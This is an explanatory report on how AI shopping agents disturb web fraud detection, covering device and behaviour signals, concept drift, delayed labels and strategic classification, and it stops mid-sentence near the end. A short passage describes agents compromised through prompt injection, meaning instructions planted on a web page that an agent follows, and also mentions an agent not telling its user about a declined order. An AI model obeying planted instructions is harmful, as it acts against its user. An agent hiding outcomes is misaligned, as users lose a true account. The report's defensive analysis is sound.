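# Detecting fraud and abuse when AI agents replace human behaviour online

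## How fraud detection reads human behaviour, and what an agent removes

Fraud detection on the web means deciding, while a visitor waits, whether to trust the visitor's attempt to pay with a card, log in or open an account. The website cannot see the visitor. It receives requests from a browser and, if it runs its own script on the page, a record of how the visitor moved the mouse and filled in the form. FICO, which sells statistical models for analysing customers' transactions, writes in *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* that banks have used such models for three decades, and that all of them rely on the assumption that a human is making the transaction.

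Browsing agents weaken that assumption. A browsing agent is software in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, operates a web browser to carry out a user's task. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. Other shopping agents send orders directly to the shop's computers without using a browser. In both cases, the customer and the card are still real, but no person is typing in the order.

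### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a customer in Leeds buys a pair of walking boots for £140 from a shop that takes cards through Stripe, a payment company that documents its fraud system, Radar. When she opens the shop's page, a Stripe script reads properties of her browser, screen and device, which together make up a browser fingerprint. Hers shows an ordinary combination of a common laptop, a current browser and a British time zone. Stripe's *Advanced fraud detection* explains that combinations few real computers would have can expose a fraudulent transaction. Automated scripts tend to produce such combinations because they often run in a headless browser, one with no visible window. Platforms also use fingerprints to recognise devices they have seen before. A fraudster can abandon a stolen account in seconds but usually keeps the same laptop, so platforms flag a device with a record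 of fraud even when it appears with new credentials, as Stripe's *Identity risk scoring* describes.

Her IP address, the number that identifies her internet connection, belongs to a home broadband provider. Scripts mostly run on rented servers in data centres, and people with something to hide route their traffic through a virtual private network (VPN), the Tor anonymity network or a residential proxy, which sends it through somebody else's home connection. These signs don't prove fraud, since many honest people use a VPN. The system also checks the card. The inputs in Stripe's *Checkout fraud* include the card's country, whether the card has appeared before, and whether the billing address matches the one on file at the issuing bank, which a thief who bought the card number may not have.

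Bots get through a site and its checkout form much faster than people do, so Stripe uses mouse activity and time on each page as predictors of fraud. It also looks for pasted card numbers, because someone working through a file of stolen numbers presumably doesn't type each one out as a customer holding the card would.

Human mouse movement is harder to imitate than it looks because the body shapes it, according to *Introducing Precursor* by Elmore and Wolters of Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for more than a fifth of the web. A person's mouse path curves because the wrist pivots. The hand trembles at a characteristic frequency, the cursor overshoots and comes back, and some time passes between seeing a checkbox and clicking it. A script moves the cursor in straight lines or mathematically ideal curves, and any random jitter its developer adds isn't constrained by the body in this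 way. A good imitation can still pass for a few seconds, so Cloudflare's Precursor collects pointer and keyboard timing for the whole session.

Fraudsters often place several orders within minutes, because a stolen card is worthless once the bank blocks it. Ping Identity's *Ecommerce Fraud Prevention* gives this as the reason for velocity checks, which count purchases over a short time. FICO adds that these checks can also detect scripts, because no human can carry out hundreds of transactions in a few seconds.

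Radar combines hundreds of such factors into a risk score from 0 to 99. By default, it blocks payments that score 75 or more, according to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*. It allows payments that score from 65 to 74 but labels them "elevated" risk, and a shop may send these orders to its staff for review. The shop can also request 3D Secure, in which the customer's bank asks her to confirm the payment, for instance with a one-time code. If the payment for the boots scores 12, for example, the order goes through.

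Stripe's *Risk factors recommendations* estimates how much each type of data improves its fraud model: 36% for device characteristics and activity indicators together, 12% for the IP address, 11% for the customer's email, 3% for the name and 1% for the billing address. The 36% does not separate device from behaviour, and Stripe may have an interest in a high figure because it wants shops to install its browser script. Even so, the estimate for device and activity data is three times the next highest, and this is the data an agent disturbs most.

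### Precision, recall and false declines

A fraud detection system's precision is the share of flagged cases that are fraud, and its recall is the share of all fraud that it flags. A false decline is an honest purchase that the system refuses.

Take 10,000 orders, of which 100 are fraudulent, and a system that declines 120 orders and catches 80 of the frauds. Its precision is 80 out of 120, or 67%. Its recall is 80%, and it has turned away 40 honest customers. Now add 500 honest orders that agents place, and let the system decline a fifth of them because they look like the work of scripts. Recall stays at 80%. Precision drops to 36%, and false declines go from 40 to 140. The numbers are invented, but they show how a detector can catch exactly as much fraud as before and still become much worse for the shop. (Statisticians call such a change in the data concept drift.)

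A published figure may cover only one kind of error. Stripe advertises 95% precision in blocking fraudulent free trials, which means that about one blocked trial in twenty was honest, but the figure doesn't show how many fraudulent trials got through. False declines are also easy to undercount. In *Three of the biggest fraud trends from MRC Vegas 2026*, Krauss (2026) reports that Roberta Del Monte Radford, who works on payment risk at Airbnb, thinks a declined customer may take years of future business elsewhere. She would challenge only the 1% of traffic that has proved risky, which requires a way to identify that traffic.

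### The same boots, bought by an agent

Now the customer tells an agent to find the boots in her size and pay for them. The signals the shop receives depend on where the agent runs.

The agent may run in her own browser, as Claude for Chrome and Comet do. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, put seven browsing agents through tasks on a test website and found that most of the local ones reported the fingerprint of the machine they ran on. On a Mac, three of them (OpenAI's Atlas, Claude and the open-source Browser Use) produced the same fingerprint. Such an agent connects through her home broadband. It can also share her cookies and logged-in sessions, as CHEQ, a vendor, describes in its analysis of Claude's Chrome extension. The device and network checks therefore correctly identify her laptop in Leeds.

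Atlas, Comet and ChatGPT Agent pasted text into form fields in these tests instead of typing it, and a pasted card number is one of the things Stripe counts against a buyer. If the agents handle card numbers the same way, legitimate orders will show a behaviour that used to suggest fraud. Skyvern, another open-source tool that runs locally, also interfered with the device check by overriding parts of its fingerprint. It reported a New York time zone on a machine where the other agents reported Los Angeles.

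ChatGPT Agent and Meta's Manus run on remote servers, so the shop fingerprints a machine that the customer has never touched. Manus consistently reported 4 GB of memory, no installed fonts and a clock set to universal time. ChatGPT Agent reported thirteen processor cores and a single font, Calibri. Older fraud rules would treat these values as highly suspicious. Sardine's *Rethinking Fraud Prevention for Agentic Commerce*, a white paper from a fraud-prevention vendor, rightly argues that wrong data is worse than missing data. The shop can see when a field is blank, but a wrong IP address distorts every calculation that uses it, such as the distance between the buyer and the delivery address or the number of orders from one connection.

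In the third form, no web page loads. The agent and the shop exchange structured messages through an interface made for software to open a checkout, add the boots, choose delivery and pay. Stripe's *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce* describes this exchange for one standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, and Stripe developed another with OpenAI in 2025. In *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce*, Sadanani, who works on agent payments at Stripe, writes that fingerprints, mouse movements, battery level and window size all disappear. The payment history remains. Even if the customer is new to the shop, Stripe has probably seen her and her card before, and it can attach its own risk estimates to the payment token that the agent hands over. A shop that relies on its own records has much less information, because most of these orders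 resemble a guest checkout, where the shop learns who is buying only at payment.

Velocity and the bank's challenge change in all three forms. An agent hunting for a bargain may try several shops, cards or prices in quick succession with its user's permission. FICO's conclusion that this "kills velocity as a signal" seems too strong. Attempts can still be counted, but as FICO itself notes, nobody yet has a baseline for what is normal for agents. 3D Secure assumes that a person is paying attention, so if the code arrives while the customer is asleep, the bank may record a failed check. Sardine expects these failures and the agent's repeated attempts to feed into banks' risk models until the customer has more payments declined even when she shops by hand. This is a forecast, but the mechanism is plausible.

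| Signal | Agent in the customer's own browser | Agent in a remote data centre | Agent calling the shop's interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | Mostly survives | Changes: describes the provider's machine | Vanishes |
| IP address and location | Survives | Changes: points to the data centre | Missing, or points to the provider |
| Cookies and login | Survives | Vanishes unless the customer logs in there | Mostly vanishes |
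| Mouse, typing, scrolling | Changes: describes the agent | Changes: describes the agent | Vanishes |
| Purchase velocity | Changes: fast can be honest | Changes, and strangers may share one device profile | Changes: fast can be honest |
| Card and payment history | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Bank challenge (3D Secure) | Works if the customer is at hand | Works if the customer is at hand | Works if the customer is at hand |

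### Abuse that needs no stolen card

Shops and online services also use the same signals beyond the checkout. Fraudsters open fake accounts in bulk to collect welcome bonuses or reuse promotions. In an account takeover, they get into a real customer's account, often by trying passwords leaked from another site. Scalpers run scripts that buy up tickets or limited-edition trainers for resale. Free-trial abusers sign up with no intention of paying, which costs AI companies money because their trials use computing power. Bakouch's *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* links more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies on Stripe's network to people who open multiple accounts.

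The usual defence against fake accounts is to recognise the device. Stripe's *New account fraud prevention tools* describes how a script turns dozens of browser attributes into a stable identifier, or fingerprint, that persists after the user clears cookies. Remote agents especially undermine this defence. Wang and colleagues recorded a thousand Manus sessions, and about 97% had the same fingerprint. If Manus presents much the same machine for all its customers, a hundred people who each use it to sign up for one free trial will look like one person signing up a hundred times.

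Scalping is hard to detect from individual purchase requests, because a fan's agent that buys one concert ticket the second sales open can send the same request as a reseller's agent that is buying one of four hundred.

### Automation, identity and harm

When honest shoppers did their own clicking, a site could treat automation as a fair sign of harm. The sign was always imperfect because, as Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) puts it, "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." Now that honest shoppers also use agents, it fails often enough that a defender has to ask separately whether a visitor is automated, whose agent it is, and whether it is doing harm.

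Cloudflare's bot score estimates only whether a request is automated. It runs from 1 to 99, and a score below 30 means that software probably made the request. Even this narrow question can lack a single answer for a whole session, because some sessions pass from human to agent and back. In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore describe a user who browses a store and then leaves the checkout to an assistant.

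To know whose agent is visiting, a shop must identify both the product and the person who sent it. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) identify the product for six agents in a controlled test. Some of the traces they use reflect the host machine more than the agent. For example, the six agents fell into two groups by the order in which their browsers listed the encryption methods they accept, which the researchers attribute to the machines the agents ran on. Even if a shop could identify the product perfectly, it would not know which customer sent the agent or what she had authorised.

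Harm depends on purpose and outcome, but companies still combine it with the other questions. According to Bakouch, Radar's bot score estimates how likely it is that a malicious bot made a payment, so a single number covers both automation and malice. Harm can also occur without malicious intent. Sardine gives the hypothetical example of an agent that buys a band's new album when the customer wanted concert tickets. The customer then disputes the charge, which looks much like fraud to the shop.

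These distinctions yield four kinds of agent. A disclosed honest agent works for its user and identifies itself to the site, which some operators accept because it gets them reliable access. An undisclosed honest agent also works for its user but does not identify itself. Cloudflare says some operators avoid disclosure because they expect sites to block them, while others want anonymity or are acting for end users. Many browsing agents send the same generic identification as any Chrome-like browser, according to Wang and colleagues, so the site may not know that an agent has visited.

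A malicious agent works for someone who means harm. It may imitate an honest agent or hide that it is an agent. It may also be an ordinary commercial product whose user signed up with a stolen identity and card. Sardine expects to see this scheme.

A compromised agent has valid credentials but acts for someone other than its user. An attacker can compromise an agent through prompt injection, by planting instructions on a web page that the agent reads and follows. An attacker can also take over the customer's account with the AI company, change the delivery address and order goods. The shop then receives an order from a genuine, correctly identified agent with the right card. The only unusual detail is the changed delivery address, and honest customers change their addresses too.

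## What the theory of concept drift predicts when agents arrive

A fraud detector learns from past sessions that the shop already knows were fraudulent or honest. Let X be everything the detector measures about a session, such as the browser fingerprint, the mouse path and the card's history, and let Y be 1 if the session is fraudulent and 0 if it is honest. The joint distribution p(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination of X and Y. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) calls this distribution a concept and defines concept drift as any difference between the distribution at one time and at a later time. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Microsoft, counts a difference as drift only when it exceeds a chosen threshold.

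### What changes

The joint distribution p(X,Y) equals p(X) × p(Y|X). Here p(X) is how often each pattern of measurements occurs, and p(Y|X), which a detector estimates, is the probability that a session with a given pattern is fraud. The overall fraud rate p(Y) is the average of p(Y|X) over all sessions, so, as Webb and colleagues point out, it can change only if p(X) or p(Y|X) changes.

The names for these changes vary. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) uses "real drift" for a change in p(Y|X) and "virtual drift" for a change in p(X), but notes that "concept drift" sometimes means only real drift.

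Agents can change all of these quantities. When customers like the one in Leeds hand their shopping to agents, p(X) changes because pasted form fields and data-centre addresses become more common, even though the same people are buying the same boots.

The same measurements may also come to indicate a different level of risk. Once honest agents also paste card numbers from rented servers, that pattern implies less risk than it used to, so p(Y|X) has changed. How far it changes depends on what the shop records, so two shops with identical visitors can face different kinds of drift. If the shop records a reliable sign that the visitor is, say, ChatGPT Agent, honest agents fill a region of X that used to be empty, and p(Y|X) stays the same in the older regions. Without such a sign, the agents fall in the same region as the scripts, and p(Y|X) changes there.

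The fraud rate could rise or fall. An agent that compares prices at six shops adds an honest session at each, which lowers the share of sessions that are fraudulent. But Mao and colleagues note that fraudsters who find a loophole place many more orders, and agents make extra orders easier to place.

Besides these shifts, agents are a kind of visitor that older training data do not contain. For a detector that sorts sessions into fraud and honest, honest agents are a new group within the honest class, and the detector must extrapolate to them from people and scripts. This doesn't quite fit what the drift literature calls "novel class appearance", which refers to a label that did not exist before. A compromised agent is harder to label, because the order is fraudulent even though the customer is honest.

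Most of the drift agents cause should be what Webb and colleagues call subconcept drift, a change in p(Y|X) that affects only part of the input space. Their example is a new form of fraud that leaves older forms unchanged. For human shoppers, a trembling mouse path still indicates what it did before agents arrived, so a shop has little reason to discard its model for human sessions.

The pace of change is harder to predict. Webb and colleagues describe how chip cards changed card fraud gradually as customers received them, and customers could adopt agents just as gradually. But when a company runs an agent on its own servers, one software release can change the agent's behaviour for every customer.

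Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, a research agenda from Booking.com, separate natural drift, which has causes outside the fraud-detection system, from adversarial drift, which fraudsters cause to evade it. In their experience, changes to the shop's platform tend to be sudden, while fraudsters tend to change their behaviour gradually, and they call for methods that can distinguish the two kinds of drift. Agents would make the two harder to tell apart, since honest customers and fraudsters may adopt the same agent product over the same months. Tax and colleagues also warn that systems which flag anything unusual produce a spike of false alarms whenever honest behaviour changes. Honest agents are likely to set off these alarms because their behaviour is unusual compared with that of human customers.

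### A worked example

In this invented example, a shop has 1,000,000 sessions, 2,000 (0.2%) of them fraudulent. Its detector flags 90% of the fraudulent sessions and 1% of the honest human ones. That makes 1,800 correct flags and 9,980 wrong ones, so precision is about 15%.

The precision is low because fraud is rare, and real systems have the same problem. *Detecting organized eCommerce fraud using scalable categorical clustering* (2019) reports a method that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of legitimate orders, but its precision was too low to cancel orders automatically.

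Now 5% of the honest sessions come from agents, and the detector flags 60% of those. The numbers of frauds and sessions stay the same. (A later section covers controlled tests that measure how often detectors actually misclassify agents.)

| | Humans only | Honest agents arrive | Agents exempt, half of fraudsters switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 1,800 | 1,800 | 900 |
| Frauds missed | 200 | 200 | 1,100 |
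| Honest humans flagged | 9,980 | 9,481 | 9,481 |
| Honest agents flagged | 0 | 29,940 | 0 |
| Precision | 15.3% | 4.4% | 8.7% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 45% |

When the honest agents arrive, precision falls to about 4.4%. Agents make up 5% of honest traffic but now receive three out of four wrong flags.

The shop might respond by exempting agents from the detector. If half of the fraudsters then switch to agents, the detector checks only 1,000 of the 2,000 frauds and catches 900 of them, so recall falls from 90% to 45%. The 1,100 missed frauds show up later as chargebacks. Until then, fraud may appear to have fallen, because the shop is flagging fewer sessions and finding half as much fraud as before.

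Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, write precision in a form that helps to separate the causes. If π is the fraud rate, R is recall and S is specificity, the share of honest sessions that the detector leaves alone, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)(1 − S)).

Precision depends on π, but recall and specificity do not, provided that fraudulent and honest sessions each look the way they did before. Suppose the fraud rate in the humans-only shop halves to 0.1%. Precision drops from 15.3% to 8.3%, even though the detector works as well as before. That is close to the 8.7% in the last column of the table, where fraudsters are getting past the detector. A shop that tracks only precision could easily confuse the two cases. It can tell them apart by using recall and specificity, and can also detect the arrival of honest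 agents, which lowers specificity from 99% to about 96% without changing recall.

To compute either one, though, the shop has to know which sessions were fraud.

### Labels that come late

*A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021) defines verification latency as the time between a case and its label, and treats a label that never arrives as having infinite latency. In fraud detection, some labels arrive late and others never arrive, a combination that the survey says researchers have yet to explore thoroughly.

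Mao and colleagues list three sources of labels. A chargeback can take weeks or months to arrive. A decision by the shop's own reviewers takes minutes or hours, but not every shop can afford reviewers. An automatic refusal is immediate but the least reliable, since it only repeats the detector's own output.

Label delay matters more when traffic changes quickly. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) uses the ratio ρ = Δ/W, where Δ is the label delay and W is the time the drift takes. At a ratio of 0.25, labels arrive before the new pattern has replaced the old one. At 1, they reflect a mixture of the two. At 2, the pattern that produced a case is gone before its label arrives. If chargebacks take 60 days and an agent's behaviour changes over 30, the ratio is 2, and the labels a shop receives in March describe how the agent behaved in January. If a software release changes the behaviour overnight,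 the ratio is even higher.

A shop can look for drift without waiting for labels. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express, 2025) describes a detector based on statistical process control, a family of methods that factories use to notice when output strays from normal. But Tax and colleagues point out that until labels arrive, a shop can detect a change in p(Y|X) only if p(X) changes too.

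The worked example has one change of each sort, and the harmless one is much easier to detect than the harmful one. When honest agents arrive, 49,900 sessions suddenly look different, and a label-free monitor has a good chance of detecting this. When half of the fraudsters switch to agents, they add 1,000 sessions to the existing agent traffic. If those sessions look like the other agent sessions, p(X) barely changes, but the fraud rate among agents rises from zero to about 2%, ten times the shop's average.

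Even with labels, a fall in recall is hard to detect because there are few frauds. In simulations by Prati and de Faria, a monitor detected an abrupt 0.2 drop in recall only 19% of the time when about 25 frauds followed the change, and 85% of the time when about 250 did.

### Labels that never come

If the shop accepts an order, it eventually learns whether a chargeback follows. If it declines the order, there can be no chargeback to show whether the buyer was honest. A wrongly declined person may call customer service, which Mao and colleagues count as a useful correction, but an agent may just buy the boots elsewhere without telling its user about the refusal.

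So in the worked example, if the shop declines all 29,940 honest agent sessions that the detector flags, it can't use them to correct the detector. The effect of retraining the detector then depends on how the shop treats declined orders.

One option is to count the flagged sessions as fraud. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes a feedback loop in which the false positives of past models become fraud labels for later ones. With the numbers above, the new training set would label 41,421 sessions as fraud, made up of the 41,221 flagged sessions and the 200 that chargebacks revealed. Honest agents would account for 72% of them. The retrained detector would learn that most fraud looks like agent activity and decline more agent sessions, which would then be labelled as fraud too.

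The other option is to leave declined orders out of the training data. That avoids false labels, but the detector then learns nothing about the kinds of orders it always declines. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example of how this can mislead. The model accepts only cases with one particular input, all of which turn out well. Retraining on those cases pushes the model's single parameter to the largest value allowed, because nothing in the data favours a smaller one.

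Missing labels also distort the shop's estimate of its own performance. In the humans-only version of the example, if the shop learns the truth about a random tenth of its flagged sessions, it confirms 180 of the 1,800 frauds it caught, while all 200 frauds it missed come back as chargebacks. Recall appears to be 180 out of 380, or 47%, when it is actually 90%. Prati and de Faria measured a similar error, 42 percentage points, on real card transactions with simulated refusals and a 10% audit.

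The error for honest agents is in the opposite direction. After they arrive, the detector flags almost 4% of honest sessions, but a shop that counts only confirmed cases would estimate about 0.4%. If the audited tenth is a random sample, the shop can correct this by counting each audited case ten times. Prati and de Faria found that this kind of weighting nearly removed the error in recall, although they knew the exact audit rate because they had set it.

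A shop can get such a random sample by accepting some orders it would otherwise decline. Tax and colleagues call this a control group and warn that it means deliberately letting fraud happen. Letting through 1% of the flagged sessions in the example would admit about 18 frauds and show that roughly 300 flagged agents were honest. That seems acceptable if the shop sells boots, but perhaps less so if it sells laptops. Tax and colleagues also suggest choosing orders where a mistake would cost little or where the model is most uncertain, as it often will be about agents' orders.

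Human review is the alternative, but it may cost too much for small payments by agents. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) measured a median payment of $0.007 and calculated that one human review costs about a dollar, or 143 times as much. For payments that small, it's cheaper to let a sample through and see what happens.

### Fraudsters who respond to the detector

In the worked example, half of the fraudsters switched to agents because the shop exempted agents. Drift of this kind is a response to the detector, and the theory of strategic classification studies it. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set it up as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury moves first and publishes a rule f that gives each input a score of 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant starts with an input x, sees the rule, and may change x to some other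 input y at a cost c(x,y). Contestant picks the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x,y).

A rejected Contestant gains 2 points by moving from −1 to 1, so it changes the input only if the lowest-cost acceptable alternative costs less than 2. Jury wins by giving the changed input the label that was correct for the original. An ordinary detector is trained on inputs from before anyone had a reason to alter them, but then has to classify altered ones.

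Two examples in the paper show that some signals are much harder to game than others. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, but if a school used it for admissions, parents could buy books that nobody reads. A spammer whose message contains a link to malware can get past a filter by deleting the link, but then the message is useless to the spammer. Card thieves face a similar problem with the delivery address, because they need the goods to arrive somewhere they can collect them.

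Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It outperformed a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only slightly and the researchers had misjudged how hard gaming it was. They also argue against relying on secrecy, since rules leak and outsiders can work them out by watching what gets accepted.

Some of the model's assumptions fit fraud better than others. It assumes that changing a feature doesn't change the true label, which seems right for fraud because a thief who moves the mouse like an honest customer is still a thief. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) objects that changing a feature can also change the true label, as when a student studies for a test and learns something. The assumption that fraudsters calculate perfectly is less safe, and *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026)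 disputes it. Fraudsters also can't edit the detector's inputs directly, as Tax and colleagues note. They have to find actions on the site that produce the inputs they want.

Ready-made agents remove much of that last difficulty. Nearly all the Manus sessions that Wang and colleagues recorded shared one fingerprint, so a fraudster who subscribes to Manus will probably look like its honest customers. The fraudster pays only for the subscription and can spread that cost over many orders. If a shop exempts agents, the theory predicts that every fraudster who can earn more than the subscription costs will switch to an agent. By that reasoning, the worked example overstates recall, which would be zero if they all switched.

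Honest agents also have a reason to change their inputs. A wrongly rejected Contestant gains as much from acceptance as a fraudster does, so a company whose agent keeps getting declined has a motive to make it type and move the mouse like a person. That work would make it easier for everyone else to imitate people.

### The forging-cost test

The same reasoning, with money in place of points, gives a test for any signal that a shop might ask agents to supply. A fraudster has a financial reason to forge the signal when the cost of forging it, k, is less than the expected gain, G.

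G is usually less than the price of the goods. A thief might resell the £140 boots for £70, and if the forged signal raises the chance of acceptance by only 50 percentage points, G is £35. The cost k is what the thief pays per fraud using the cheapest method, whether that is faking the signal, stealing it or renting it from someone who has a real one. A program that imitates human mouse movement might cost £5,000 to write, which is 50p per order if it is used for 10,000 orders.

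A signal works against any fraud for which k is greater than G. It may therefore protect a shop that sells socks but not one that sells laptops.

Even when forging one unit of a signal is cheap, a shop may be able to ask for more units. Suppose the signal is a record of past orders that the customer paid for and never disputed, and that each one costs a fraudster £10 to fake. One past order won't stop somebody who expects to gain £70. Eight will, because they cost £80. But honest customers have to be able to supply eight as well. If each costs an honest customer h, and having the new order accepted is worth B to her, the shop needs a number n for which

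n × k > G and n × h < B.

Ignoring rounding, such a number exists only if k/h is greater than G/B. If acceptance is worth £5 to the honest customer, G/B is 14, so forging a past order must cost more than 14 times what it costs her to have a genuine one.

A signal stays useful for detecting fraud only while forging it costs more than the fraud earns, or while honest users can produce it so much more cheaply than fraudsters that the shop can require enough of it to make forging unprofitable.

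Stricter tests also place demands on people who have done nothing wrong. If a test requires eight past orders, a regular customer already has them and has nothing extra to do, but a new customer has none. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) uses the term "social burden" for the average effort or expense that deserving people would need to be accepted. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a simple example in which the decision-maker raises the passing score to 52 to keep out cheats. People who score 50 or 51 are qualified, but they now have to work to reach 52.

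Human-like mouse movement passes the test as long as honest customers do their own clicking, because they produce it without effort and a fraudster has to work to fake it. It fails when agents do the clicking, because an honest agent has no hand and must fake the movement with about as much effort as a fraudster's agent. The ratio k/h is then close to 1, and a shop that demands more convincing movement increases the effort equally for both.

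The test does not apply to fraud that requires no forgery. Six of the twenty types of fraud in Srivastava and Paul's benchmark involve a counterparty that is who it claims to be, such as a seller that delivers a real service but overcharges the agent.

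## Experiments on transaction data: drift, late labels and adaptive fraudsters

Most experiments on drift in fraud detection use data from before AI agents could make purchases for people. All the card transactions in this section took place in 2017 or earlier, and even the experiments published in 2026 reuse old records, some of which concern electricity prices or insects rather than payments. The experiments still show how well the standard remedies work when the honest customers are people.

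### Four kinds of shopping day

Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019), in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, measured how much card spending changes from day to day. Their data covered Belgian credit cards used in physical shops over the 92 days from 1 March to 31 May 2015. For every pair of days, they trained a classifier to guess which day a transaction came from. They trained it on 20,000 transactions from each day and tested it on another 5,000 from each. If it guessed well, spending had changed between those days. The method measures changes in p(X), the mix of transactions, and needs no fraud labels.

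The days fell into four groups that almost matched the calendar: working days, Saturdays with most Fridays, Sundays with public holidays, and weekdays in the Easter school holidays.

Lucas and colleagues then gave a fraud detector the type of day as an extra input. They trained it on seven days of transactions, skipped a week because investigators take about that long to verify alerts, and tested it on the following seven days. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between precision and recall in one number. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about the fraction of transactions that are fraudulent.

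| Test week in 2015 | Without day type | With day type |
|---|---|---|
| 16–22 March | 0.190 | 0.175 |
| 23–29 March | 0.288 | 0.303 |
| 30 March–5 April | 0.131 | 0.142 |
| 6–12 April | 0.256 | 0.273 |
| 13–19 April | 0.131 | 0.126 |
| Average | 0.199 | 0.204 |

With the extra input, the detector's average score rose by 2.5%, but it did worse in two of the five weeks. The score also varied far more between weeks than the extra input changed it in any week. Without the extra input, the score fell by more than half from one week to the next at the end of March. Lucas and colleagues say the small gain could disappear in a detector with better inputs.

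A shop could use the same method on agent traffic by training a classifier to tell this week's sessions from last month's. The classifier would probably detect a new agent product quickly, and it wouldn't need the agent's cooperation. But the Belgian result suggests that knowing honest behaviour has changed may do little to improve fraud detection. The researchers also knew in advance from the calendar which days would be unusual, whereas a shop may not know when an AI company will release a new version of its agent.

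### Learning from investigators and from chargebacks

Banks and payment companies get some labels from investigators within days and the rest much later. In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) describe a system that learns from the early and late labels separately. They worked with Worldline, a payments company, on 12 million card transactions over 60 days, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. The system raises 100 alerts a day from roughly 200,000 transactions, and investigators contact the cardholders to find out which alerts are fraud.

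One model, the feedback classifier, trains on these recent alerts. Another, the delayed classifier, trains on transactions old enough that the company can treat their labels as settled. The risk score is a weighted average of the two:

score = w × (delayed classifier's estimate) + (1 − w) × (feedback classifier's estimate).

Suppose a new kind of fraud appeared last week. The delayed classifier's training data contains no examples of it, so the classifier gives a transaction a risk of 0.1. The feedback classifier was trained on several confirmed cases and gives the same transaction 0.9. With w at 0.5, the combined score is 0.5, which may be enough for an alert. If a single model were trained on all the data, the few hundred recent alerts would have little influence among millions of older transactions.

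Carcillo and colleagues took this design from their earlier work and didn't measure here how much the split improves detection. The design also has a weakness that they point out in any model trained only on the riskiest cases, which is that those cases don't represent honest customers well.

Agents could also make the investigators' labels less reliable. Investigators rely on cardholders to know what they bought. If an agent chose the shop, the cardholder may not recognise the shop's name and may say the purchase wasn't hers. The feedback classifier would then be trained within days on a legitimate order labelled as fraud. Investigators could avoid some of these errors by asking whether the cardholder uses an agent and checking its order history, but that takes longer, and the team has 100 alerts to get through.

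### Which transactions to check

Investigators normally check the transactions with the highest risk scores. This catches fraud now but provides little training data on transactions with low scores. Active learning uses some of the checks on transactions whose labels might improve the detector more, such as random ones or those whose classification is least certain.

Carcillo and colleagues tested this by using five of the 100 daily checks for exploration instead of the riskiest cases. Checking random transactions made the detector significantly worse, and none of the exploratory strategies on its own beat checking only the riskiest cases. The low fraud rate helps to explain this. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, five random checks a day for 60 days should find less than one fraud. Checking uncertain cases is hardly better. In a separate 15-day sample, only 0.35% of the cards with scores near 0.5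 were fraudulent, against 62% of those with scores above 0.99.

An easier method worked better. Each day the researchers took 1,000 random transactions that nobody had checked and labelled them all honest, which raised precision among the top 100 alerts by 5.84%. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, about two of those labels would be wrong, and the other 998 would be correct examples of ordinary customer behaviour for the model to learn from.

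Labelling a random sample of sessions as honest could help with declined orders that never get a label. If 5% of a shop's sessions come from honest agents and it labels 1,000 random sessions honest each day, about 50 of them will be agent sessions, including some that the detector declined. Training on those declined sessions would help correct the detector's false alarms. The method relies on fraud being rare, though. If fraudsters switch to agents and 2% of agent sessions become fraudulent, as in the earlier worked example, the shop would train its detector to treat about one fraudulent agent session a day as honest.

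I would not conclude from the Worldline result that random checks are useless for agents.

Random checks failed at Worldline because they found almost no fraud. But a shop whose detector wrongly flags honest agents needs to find honest orders, and a small random sample of its flagged agent orders would soon include some. Carcillo and colleagues also cite earlier research in which random checks were better at finding drift far from the cases a model scores as borderline. Agents could cause that kind of drift, because a detector may classify them as scripts with high confidence.

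Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022), in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, kept the total number of checks fixed but did more of them just after a change in the data. They requested labels at four times the normal rate after a drift alarm, then at half the normal rate until the average returned to normal. A team that normally checks 100 cards a day would check 400 a day for four days and 50 a day for the next 24. The method improved accuracy considerably in their tests on synthetic and real data, none of it from payments. A fraud team would struggle to quadruple its work overnight, and it would have to know that the change had happened.

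### What late labels cost

In the simplest experiment, label delay postponed detection by the length of the delay. *What Changed?* (2026) tested a monitor that checks separately for changes in p(X) and in p(Y|X). Detecting a change in p(Y|X) took 1,300 cases with no delay, 2,300 when labels came 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when they came 2,000 cases late. The delay caused no false alarms and did not affect the detection of changes in p(X), which needs no labels.

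The model keeps making decisions before the labels arrive. *DT-GOL* (2026) uses "blind adaptation" for the period when a new pattern has begun but the labels still describe the old one. A model that updates continuously keeps learning the old pattern during this period.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* shows how bad this can get.

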